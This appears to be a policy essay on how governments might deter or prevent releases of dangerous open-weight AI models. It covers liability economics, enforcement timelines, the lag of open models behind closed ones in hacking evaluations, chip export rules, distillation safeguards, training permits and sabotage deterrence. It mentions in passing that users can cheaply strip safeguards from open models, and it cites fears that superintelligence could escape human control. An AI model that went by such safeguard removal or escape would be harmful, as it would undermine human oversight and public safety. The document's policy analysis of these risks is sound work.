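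Shavell argues that liability can work better than regulation when the regulator knows too little about a risk. If it does not know how likely someone is to step on a live wire, it does better to penalise the resulting injuries than to guess at the right penalty for leaving the wire exposed. A large AI firm knows its training data and test results better than any official does, but a government may know more about weapons, including classified facts that the firm could not use to judge its own model. In an extension of Shavell's model that covers such divided knowledge, a party that underestimates the danger takes even less care under liability, and a regulator's standard can correct the mistake. A small group is likely to need that correction most, because it may never have tested for dangerous abilities. Sometimes the government can tell the group about the danger. But a state-backed laboratory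 may already share its own government's knowledge while outsiders have little, and an anonymous uploader may not care.

The best argument for liability in ordinary life is that it costs less to administer than punishing all dangerous behaviour. Most careless acts hurt nobody, and Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, guesses that punishing all dangerous behaviour would mean at least a thousand times as many cases as waiting for injuries. This matters much less for leading models, because so few organisations can train them. Checking every release by 20 large firms and state-backed laboratories would be closer to inspecting nuclear power stations than to policing every driver, although inspecting a foreign laboratory would also require its government's consent. Small groups and anonymous users would be harder to check because they produce thousands of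 derivatives, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that removing safeguards takes so little computing that it would fall below any threshold for a significant modification. The remedies it lists include liability for those who deploy modified models and for platforms that host them without proper checks.

Liability alone therefore looks inadequate for releases that could cause a catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) broadly favours using liability for advanced AI, but accepts that the law of damages acts too late to prevent every harm and needs regulation alongside it. This does not show that an enforcer must act before publication. A fine for publishing without approval comes after the upload but before most of the harm, and it avoids several of liability's weaknesses.

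An example from Shavell's 2003 paper shows how much deterrence depends on whether a developer is punished for the release itself or only for resulting harm. Suppose a release brings the developer a benefit of $50 million and has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the benefit, so the developer should not publish. If it pays only when harm occurs, it needs assets of at least $500 million before the threat deters it, because 10% of $500 million is $50 million. If it is certain to be fined $100 million for the release itself, assets of $50 million are enough.

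Compulsory insurance can also make liability affect developers sooner. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on advanced AI, explains that a developer with few assets has no reason to insure against damages it could never pay, so the government must require it to. The insurer then charges more for riskier conduct, and the developer pays for the danger in advance. The paper cites strong evidence from environmental law that judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay damages, behave differently and that compulsory insurance can help. However, insurers have few past AI disasters from which to calculate premiums, and they would see only the developers who applied for cover.

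In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use rules and liability together, because rules set a minimum level of care and liability encourages riskier parties to exceed it. When the injurer has very little to lose or is very unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing and only the rules help prevent harm.

### Twenty developers

Even a threat that deters most developers can fail to prevent a release. Suppose 20 developers could each publish a model with some dangerous skill, and the threat has an independent 95% chance of deterring each one. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one release.

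| Developers | Chance that the threat deters each | Expected releases | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0.25 | 23% |
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 88% |
| 20 | 95% | 1 | 64% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 0.06 | 6% |

Preventing releases has the same weakness as threatening those who make them, because either measure has to succeed with every developer. If all 20 developers try to publish, and a preventive system stops each attempt with a probability of 95%, the chance of at least one release is again 64%. The calculation therefore gives no reason to prefer prevention, but it does show that governments need a very reliable measure or few developers to apply it to.

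Prevention without penalties could even do worse, because a developer who loses nothing by failing can try again. With a 5% chance of success each time, a developer who makes 14 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The two approaches work better together. If a threat deters 95% of developers and a preventive system stops 95% of the rest, the chance of at least one release among 20 developers falls to about 5%. That estimate is optimistic, because a developer determined enough to ignore the threat is probably also better at evading the controls.

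Differences between developers make the result worse. If 19 of them each hold back with a probability of 99.5% and the last with a probability of only 10%, the average is still 95%, but the chance of at least one release rises to 91%. An enforcer would gain almost nothing from frightening the 19 more and should focus on the last developer, perhaps using means other than the threat of punishment.

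For some dangers, though, the number and timing of releases matter more than whether one ever happens. The threat has cut the expected number of releases from 20 to one, which is valuable if each release brings new tools or new users. It also delays the first release. If each developer's 5% chance of publishing is spread evenly over a year and stays the same in later years, the first release comes after about a year on average. Software companies could find and repair many flaws in that time.

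### The case for relying on deterrence

Most developers of leading open-weight models are companies that an enforcer can identify and locate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Meta, and MacCarthy adds Moonshot and Reflection AI. Companies like these have executives who travel, staff who want visas and investors who dislike lawsuits, and many want foreign customers. A developer may earn nothing directly from publishing weights, but it can earn money from hosted access and commercial licences, which an enforcer can block in its own market. MacCarthy proposes making safety testing a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed.

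MacCarthy also rejects the argument that a ban is pointless if criminals can evade it. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images, and they keep these bans even though all three persist, because reducing a harm is worthwhile. The comparison with guns is loose, because guns cannot be copied as files can. Child abuse images are a closer match because, like model weights, they are files that anyone can copy and nobody can fully recall, yet governments still prosecute the people who make them.

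A ban on a dangerous model also makes publishing it less attractive to a developer who wants users, because fewer people will use it. In Becker's terms, the ban lowers the developer's benefit (B) as well as raising the expected penalty. It would do much less to discourage somebody who wanted criminals to have the model.

An enforcer can also penalise steps that come before publication. Schelling recommended attaching threats to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it, and remarked that a man who means to kick a dog should face a small punishment for each step towards it. A developer might have to report a large training run, submit the finished model for testing, and give 60 days' notice before uploading any weights. Breaking any of these duties would be an offence whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous. If the enforcer discovers the breach while the weights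 are still private, it has a strong reason to act because the harm can still be prevented.

Penalties for failing to give notice of a release can be fairly small. Shavell observes that the government can make a firm install $1,000 fire extinguishers with a fine of slightly more than $1,000, provided the fine is certain to be imposed. Similarly, a firm that intends to obey the law will give notice if the fine exceeds the cost of the paperwork and the delay. A firm that intends to defy a publication ban will compare the fine with the whole benefit of a surprise release, so a small fine will not stop it. It may also keep its preparations secret until the upload, so that the enforcer discovers the failure to notify and the illegal release at the same time. Notification duties therefore have the most effect on developers who are careless or undecided.

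### Which releasers threats can hold back

Threats of punishment should work best on large firms inside the enforcer's jurisdiction, and nearly as well on foreign firms that earn much of their income there. These firms are easy to identify, have plenty to lose, and can usually make money from a dangerous model by hosting it without publishing its weights. A foreign firm that sells mainly at home has less reason to worry, unless its own government shares the enforcer's concern.

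To deter a state-backed laboratory, the enforcer has to influence the government that backs it. That government can order the laboratory to keep the model private, but if it wants the model public, fines are irrelevant. The enforcer then has to rely on sanctions or threats to sabotage training, either of which could start a wider conflict.

Members of a small group may fear prison or the loss of their cloud accounts if they live somewhere that cooperates with enforcement. Fines will do little to deter them, and a group that acts out of conviction may accept the risk of punishment.

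The threat of punishment has little effect on an uploader who is confident of staying anonymous. An enforcer can instead penalise companies that fail to protect their weights, since those companies are easy to find. It can also encourage developers to give each person with access a traceable copy or link, as Meta seems to have done with LLaMA, so that insiders cannot count on anonymity, though outside thieves would remain hard to deter.

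Deterrence is most likely to work while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, because almost everyone who can afford that has something to lose. As training gets cheaper, a larger share of the people who can publish a dangerous model will be hard to deter.

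## How much time enforcers have before publication

When threats fail to deter a developer, the enforcer has to stop the release itself, and it has to do so before the weights are public. It will be in time only if

detection + assessment + decision + action < lead time.

Enforcement time is how long the enforcer takes to notice a warning, find out whether the model is dangerous, decide what to do and do it. Lead time starts when a usable warning first exists, whether or not the enforcer has noticed it, and ends when the weights become public. If the enforcer doesn't read an announcement for two days, it has two fewer days to act before publication.

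How specific a warning must be depends on what enforcers want to do with it. News that a laboratory has started a very large training run might justify an inspection. An order not to publish has to name a developer and a model, so it requires a much more specific warning, which usually comes later.

### What takes an enforcer time

A release can be hard to detect because some developers hardly announce it. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek put an upgraded version of its reasoning model R1 on Hugging Face. According to Newsio's *China's DeepSeek quietly releases upgraded R1 AI model* (2025), the company made no official announcement. *DeepSeek updates its R1 reasoning AI model, releases it on Hugging Face* (Wiggers, 2025) mentions a message that morning on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, and notes that the Hugging Face page had only weights and configuration files, with no description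 of the model. An enforcer that relied on press releases in English would have learned of the upgrade from the news. To learn of such releases sooner, it would have to follow each developer's accounts on several platforms and watch the model hubs for new files.

Assessment is the stage with the best public record, because two government testers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publish dated results. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026, and the two testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) seven days later. They said they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall score for the model's hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

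A fuller assessment can take much longer. CAISI published its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on 12 December 2025, 36 days after the model's release. It had less reason to hurry because the weights were already public. Both intervals also include time spent writing up the results, so officials may have known the main findings sooner.

Before publication, testers usually have to work through the developer's own servers. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, it ran the model on cloud machines it chose, which required the weights. A tester who has to send questions to a foreign company may leave out the most sensitive ones, and the company may notice the testing. Testers also need repeated attempts, because a model may succeed only occasionally. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one run out of ten. If that is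 its true success rate, testers who tried only three times would have had a 73% chance of seeing no successes.

Decisions take longer when the results fall close to a legal threshold or when several ministries are involved in them. The time needed to act on a decision depends mostly on where the developer is. A government can serve an order on a domestic company within hours. If the developer is abroad, the enforcer has to persuade another government, which will want to assess the model and decide for itself.

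Suppose detection takes one day, a preliminary assessment seven, the decision five and the action two. The total is 15 days, so if a release is announced 14 days ahead, the enforcer would be one day too late. With a 36-day assessment, it would be 30 days too late. If officials have agreed beforehand which test results would justify an order, and lawyers have already drafted it, the decision and the action might take a day each, which would cut the 15 days to ten.

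### From computing power to upload

The earlier an enforcer looks, the more time it has and the less it can tell about what the developer will eventually publish.

| Stage | Duration | What an outsider may notice | Who notices first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computing power | Varies widely, and one cluster can serve several models | Chip orders, large rental contracts | Chip sellers, cloud firms |
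| Pretraining | Weeks or months, with an economic limit of about nine months | Thousands of chips busy without a break | Cloud firms, perhaps intelligence services |
| Post-training | Roughly two months for one recent model | Little that differs from other heavy computing | Cloud firms, suppliers of training tasks |
| Testing before launch | Days at some companies, months at others | Usually nothing | Invited testers |
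| Hosted launch to publication of weights | From nothing to 14 days in recent cases | The model itself, sometimes a promised date | The public |
| Upload | Hours or less | Files waiting in a private repository | The model hub |

Chip sellers know who bought their products, although resellers can hide the final user. Enforcers cannot tell from even an accurate sales record which model the chips will train or whether the buyer will publish it. A purchase also does not necessarily mark the start of a project, because developers can add new chips to a training run already under way, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

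Pretraining gives the longest warning. Using 38 leading language models released since 2020, Epoch AI finds that the time spent on training has grown by about 1.4 times a year. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose the finishing date is fixed. A run that lasts L years has to start L years before that date, with the technology of the time, so what it achieves is proportional to

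L × e^(−gL),

where g is the rate at which chips and methods improve. This expression is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's middle estimates are that better algorithms triple the value of a given amount of computing each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, and the longest worthwhile run is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty is large, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Many runs are much shorter, particularly at developers that cannot afford to tie up a large cluster for so long.

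A cloud firm can see that a customer has kept thousands of chips busy for months. If the developer owns its data centre, an enforcer would have to rely on inspections or intelligence instead. An intelligence service with a source inside the developer might learn what the model can do and when the developer plans to publish it. Outsiders cannot judge how often services have such sources, and a government may hesitate to act on what it knows if doing so would expose a source.

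An enforcer that watched only pretraining would have missed one of the largest recent gains in hacking ability. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2, and built it on the same base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training. The new version scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws, and Z.AI says this ability developed faster than it expected. The work may have taken longer than two months, because Z.AI may have started before it released GLM-5.2. But if the developer did not foresee the result, an outsider examining the base model in June is unlikely to have done so. Moonshot AI took the same approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

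Suppliers of training material may know something about this stage. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, relays reports that American data companies sell Chinese laboratories the practice environments in which models learn skills by trial and error. A supplier that receives a large order for hacking exercises could guess what the customer is training. The article relies partly on rumour here and calls the size of this market very uncertain.

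A developer may release a model almost immediately after finishing it. Interconnects estimates that Z.AI probably takes days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. This is an outsider's guess, but the difference is plausible because the American companies spend much of that time on testing. The companies most likely to publish weights may therefore leave enforcers the least time between a model's completion and its release.

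The public can first try a model when its hosted version launches, and developers differ in how soon afterward they publish the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. DeepSeek left only hours between the two steps in August 2025, when it told users one evening that its online model had moved to version 3.1 and announced later that evening that the base model's weights were available, according to TechNode (2025).

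The intervals between a developer's releases can help enforcers predict roughly when its next model will appear. Z.AI released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, so an observer in late August might have expected another model before the end of the year. Observers can also expect the wrong model. When DeepSeek published V3.1, people were waiting for R2, which still had no confirmed release date.

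### How far open models trail closed ones

An enforcer can get a much earlier but vaguer warning from closed models. If open-weight models usually acquire a skill some months after the best closed models do, a dangerous skill in a closed model suggests that an open one will soon have it too. The four-to-seven-month estimate that Hedlin cites comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

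AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had looked likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking when they came out. It first gave them 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen needed some technical background but little security experience, while eight were hard enough for a specialist with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

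AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without help. One of these networks, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

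The same institute earlier found a gap of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. Its newer figure suggests that open models are catching up, but other estimates do not show a steady trend.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects several of the group's measurements, estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different general index and looks for the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as each open one.

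| Source and date | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, Chinese against American models | About 8 |

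CAISI's figure is the highest for general ability. It uses a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability from the best fit to all the results, plots it against the model's release date, and measures how much earlier American models reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which had been released about eight months earlier. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked as good as American ones released only two months before it.

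Estimates for this model range from two months, on tests DeepSeek selected, to eight months, on CAISI's tests. AISI's estimate, based on narrow hacking tasks, is five months. CAISI's figure is a more trustworthy measure of general ability than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. Some of those tests were also not public, so a developer could not easily have trained a model to do well on them. The choice of tests probably also explains part of the difference between CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates. In addition, CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones.

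All these figures measure how long open models took to reach levels that closed models had already passed, so they do not show how long the next step will take. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If Interconnects is right that closed developers hold back finished models for months, the gap between release dates also understates their lead. A government that tests closed models before launch could then learn of a new danger months before the public does.

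### What a general warning is good for

Enforcers can use the gap between closed and open models to estimate when a capability will become openly available, but not which release will have it. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous skill in April and the gap is between four and eight months. An open model with the same skill should appear between August and December. Enforcers do not know which company will train it, or whether and when that company will publish the weights. On these grounds, enforcers could not order anyone to hold back a model, and a four-month ban on all releases would stop many harmless ones.

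An enforcer can still use months of general warning to shorten its enforcement time. It can write the tests, arrange access to computing, decide which results would justify intervention and establish contact with the governments of likely releasers. Then, when a warning about a specific model arrives, it only has to do the work specific to that model.

Defenders can use the same months to repair their systems, and AISI describes the gap mainly as time for them to prepare. The benefit depends on how quickly repairs reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes in an update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A software company that uses the warning time to find flaws therefore also needs to deliver fixes faster.

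### Three kinds of release

The general warning is similar for most releases, but the specific notice differs greatly.

| Case | General warning | Specific notice | Time left after a one-week assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory announces the weights ahead of time | Months | Days: 12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 14 for GLM-5.3 | 5 to 7 days |
| A known laboratory uploads them unannounced | Months | Nothing, or a few hours | None |
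| An insider or thief uploads them | Months, or nothing if the model is a leading closed one | Nothing | None |

In the first row, an enforcer has about a week to decide and act, if it notices the announcement at once and already has access to the model. It would have had slightly less time with Kimi K3, whose weights were published eleven days after its hosted launch. A prepared government could meet such a deadline if the company were domestic, but it would have much more trouble persuading a foreign government within the same week. In *Import AI 465*, Clark describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for leading developers to share their models with a testing body up to 30 days before release. The full 30 days would leave more than three weeks after a one-week assessment, but an assessment as long as the one for Kimi K2 Thinking would still not fit.

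Even an announced date does not guarantee enforcers that much time. Moonshot promised the weights of K3.1 Pro "by" 4 November, so it could have published them earlier without breaking its word. A developer that hears of an investigation can deliberately publish early. The companies that offered these windows in 2026 had little reason to expect anyone to stop them. If governments began to use the windows to block releases, some developers would probably stop offering them, even though a hosted launch earns money while the developer is the only supplier and reveals faults while the developer can still withhold the weights. The notice would therefore shrink more at a company that cared mainly about spreading its model than at one that relied on API sales.

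Weights can also leak during the window. The developer's staff have access to them, and hosting companies may receive copies early to offer the model on release day. The seven providers that offered Kimi K3 the day it was released may have had it early, although a data centre with a 10-gigabit connection could have downloaded the files in about 20 minutes. The clearest precedent is the LLaMA leak of 2023, which happened about a week after Meta began sharing the models with approved researchers.

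A longer window gives the enforcer more time but also makes a leak more likely. If the chance of a leak were 1% a day, it would be 13% over 14 days and 45% over 60. At 0.1% a day, it would be 1.4% and 5.8%. These daily rates are guesses, and the true rate depends heavily on how many people hold the files. A leak ends the enforcer's window early and also lets the developer argue that an official release would add nothing to the harm.

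In the second case, the enforcer knows the laboratory and can be fairly sure that it is working on a new model, but learns of the release only when the weights are uploaded. DeepSeek's V3.1 release belongs here in practice, because the few hours between the hosted version and the weights were too short for any assessment. Better testing would not help with such a release. The enforcer would need either rules that already bind the laboratory, such as a duty to give notice, or information from inside it.

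An insider or thief who publishes a model's weights gives no notice, and can also remove the general warning provided by the gap between closed and open models. Estimates of that gap assume that the best closed models stay closed. If someone stole and published the weights of one, everybody would have its abilities at once, and defenders would lose the months they expected to have for preparation. The owner's security staff are most likely to notice such a theft in progress, and they may have only a few hours to stop it.

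## Acting before or during training

An enforcer that waits for the hosted launch may have a week to act, or no time at all. It can gain months by intervening while the developer is still gathering chips or training the model, when there are no finished weights for anyone to upload or steal.

The drawback of acting this early is that the enforcer knows little about the model. The developer may not yet have decided whether to publish the weights, and even Z.AI did not foresee how good GLM-5.3 would become at hacking. Suppose an enforcer knows of 40 large training runs, expects developers to publish a quarter of the resulting models, and expects one in ten of those to be dangerous. It would then expect only one of the 40 runs to lead to a dangerous release, and stopping them all would also block the 39 others. Most early measures therefore slow down or supervise a whole class of training instead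 of forbidding a particular model.

| Measure | What triggers it | When it takes effect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power | A large sale or rental of chips | Before training, or when an existing rental ends | Chips the developer already has, other suppliers, smaller runs |
| Blocking distillation | Suspicious use of a stronger hosted model | While the developer collects training data | Answers already collected, other models to learn from |
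| Reports and permits | A planned run above a set size | Before training starts | Smaller runs, developers beyond the law's reach |
| Threatened sabotage | Signs that a rival is close to a dangerous model | Before or during the run | Finished models, work too small to notice |

### Limits on computing power

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese firms could still rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Commerce Department decided that export controls did not cover cloud computing.

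A Commerce Department rule has narrowed the gap since 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced US chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Bureau decides each application on its merits, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

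The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. Operators cannot avoid the limit just by splitting the chips between buildings, because data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

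A developer can still do a good deal with 750 chips. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, around 40% of its rated speed, so that all of them together perform 3 × 10¹⁷. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for training DeepSeek-R1. That would take

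4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about five months. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model like R1 in a data centre just below the limit, provided that no other Chinese company was using it. A model that needed a hundred times as much computing would take more than 40 years there.

The rule applied to new shipments immediately. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one by then risk losing future chip supplies. A developer in the last weeks of a training run could finish it in that time. The rule does not affect models that have already been trained.

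The first reports on how the rule could affect release dates came a week after it took effect. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot AI rents computing power abroad to train its models. If the company lost all of it, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would come out around the middle of 2027. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November but was running late. One person told Reuters that the rule could delay it until early 2027 or beyond. KIberblick says Z.AI had been aiming for the end of the year. It also cites The Information as reporting that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

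These accounts come from anonymous insiders, who may want to blame Washington for their company's own problems or persuade it to relax the rule. Their estimates of the rule's effect are also forecasts. A rule that took effect on 19 November can hardly be the main reason GLM-5.5 missed its date that month. Moonshot's longer interval assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, which the rule does not impose. The sources describe delays and do not suggest that either company has cancelled a model, and Z.AI released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap.

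Delaying one developer's release helps only until another developer publishes an equivalent model. If the rule delayed Kimi K4 from January to July 2027 but another laboratory published an equally capable model in March, defenders would gain two months instead of six.

Developers can also look for other sources of computing power. Constantin reports that Moonshot has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.AI has begun using its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. The rule applies worldwide, so moving to Europe does not in itself avoid it, but a developer could rent from several unconnected data centres that each stay below the limit. Smuggling is another possibility. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected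 of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The rule places the same limit on a Chinese company whether it publishes its weights or keeps them private, and it places no limit on an American developer of open weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to prevent uses of AI that threaten US security, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. The same document removes an export-control category for model weights that the government created in January 2025 and never enforced. That category did not cover published weights.

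### Blocking distillation

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, saves a developer much of the work of producing good examples. The stronger model's owner can make this harder by banning accounts that send suspiciously large or systematic batches of questions, and by hiding the model's written reasoning, which is especially useful as training material. The owner can act within hours of noticing a suspicious account, without help from a foreign government.

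These safeguards seem to have delayed Chinese developers somewhat. American companies have accused both Moonshot and Z.AI of distillation. According to Constantin, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its work, and one of the two people who described Z.AI's delay said that tougher safeguards were partly to blame. Unlike the forecasts about the chip rule, these accounts describe delays that have already happened, but each comes from one anonymous person and neither includes an estimate of the weeks lost. The ordinary difficulties of training a larger model may also have contributed to Z.AI's delay.

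The main weakness of this approach is that a rival can switch to distilling other models. When OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were good enough substitutes. A government could require safeguards from every leading developer in its territory, but it could not extend them to open-weight models that people run on their own hardware. A model's owner also cannot retrieve the answers that a rival has already collected.

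Even so, blocking distillation could give defenders more time to repair their systems after a new capability appears in closed models and before it reaches open ones. If open models stay only a few months behind partly because their developers learn from closed models, better safeguards against distillation would widen that gap.

### Reports and permits for large runs

A government can require developers to report large training runs or to ask permission for them. The usual trigger is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, which a developer can estimate in advance. For a standard language model it is roughly

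6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the run needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A duty to report training runs gives the enforcer time to prepare without stopping the developer's work. Suppose a developer has to report a run 30 days before it starts, then spends four months on pretraining and two on post-training. The enforcer would learn of the model about seven months before it was finished, and officials could use that time to prepare tests and ask what the developer intends to do with the weights. By comparison, Z.AI gave two weeks' notice before publishing GLM-5.3.

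A permit requirement lets the enforcer refuse a training run or approve it with conditions that apply later, such as independent testing before any publication. With such conditions, officials do not have to guess at the start how dangerous the model will be. But every developer above the threshold has to wait for an answer, including those with harmless plans.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, finds that thresholds of this kind are common in them and usually lower than those in national laws. Researchers disagree about whether to count only pretraining or later training too. A permit that covered only pretraining would have given officials no warning of GLM-5.3. But if the total for a modified model included the computing used to train its base model, anyone who fine-tuned a large open model at home would cross the threshold. A separate, lower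 threshold for post-training would avoid both problems, though it would not cover the small training runs that users do to remove safeguards.

Permits also depend on a government's power over the developer. An American permit requirement would not bind a Chinese company training on its own chips in China, so covering every large training run would require other governments to adopt the same rules.

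### A treaty to limit training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an international agreement with that reach. They mainly want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, until it can be done safely. They fear such a system would escape human control and cause human extinction. Stopping dangerous open-weight releases would be a side effect.

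The United States and China would lead the agreement. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper threshold is low by current standards and would rule out new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

To enforce the thresholds, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and allow groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴, so an unmonitored group of chips could not approach the upper threshold in a reasonable time.

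The proposal sets its limits before training because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, and Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures. If the model's weights are public, governments have to control every private copy.

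The time a pause gains depends heavily on how many countries take part. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to such a treaty, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The treaty would also not remove models that developers had already published.

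### The threat to sabotage a run

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that does not require a treaty. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive attempt to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try, so a credible threat can work before training starts.

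This is partly a prediction about how states will behave. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence, and so will use force to stop it.

An enforcer could not simply apply the same threat to open weights. A state might attack a rival's secret project because it fears falling behind, but once a model is public, that state can use it too. To risk a conflict over a planned release, it would have to be very worried about what terrorists or criminals might do with the model. Hendrycks and colleagues treat publication as a separate problem. They consider the spread of released weights irreversible and propose a red line against releasing the most dangerous models.

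Sabotage during a training run mostly delays the developer. Developers save copies of a model at regular intervals, so if an attack crashes the computers, they may lose only the work since the last copy. If they discover hidden tampering after three months, they could lose all three months of work. Destroying the data centre causes a longer delay, but a developer with a saved copy elsewhere can resume on other machines. If the attack comes late in the run, that copy may already be good enough to publish.

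### Detection, escalation and cheaper training

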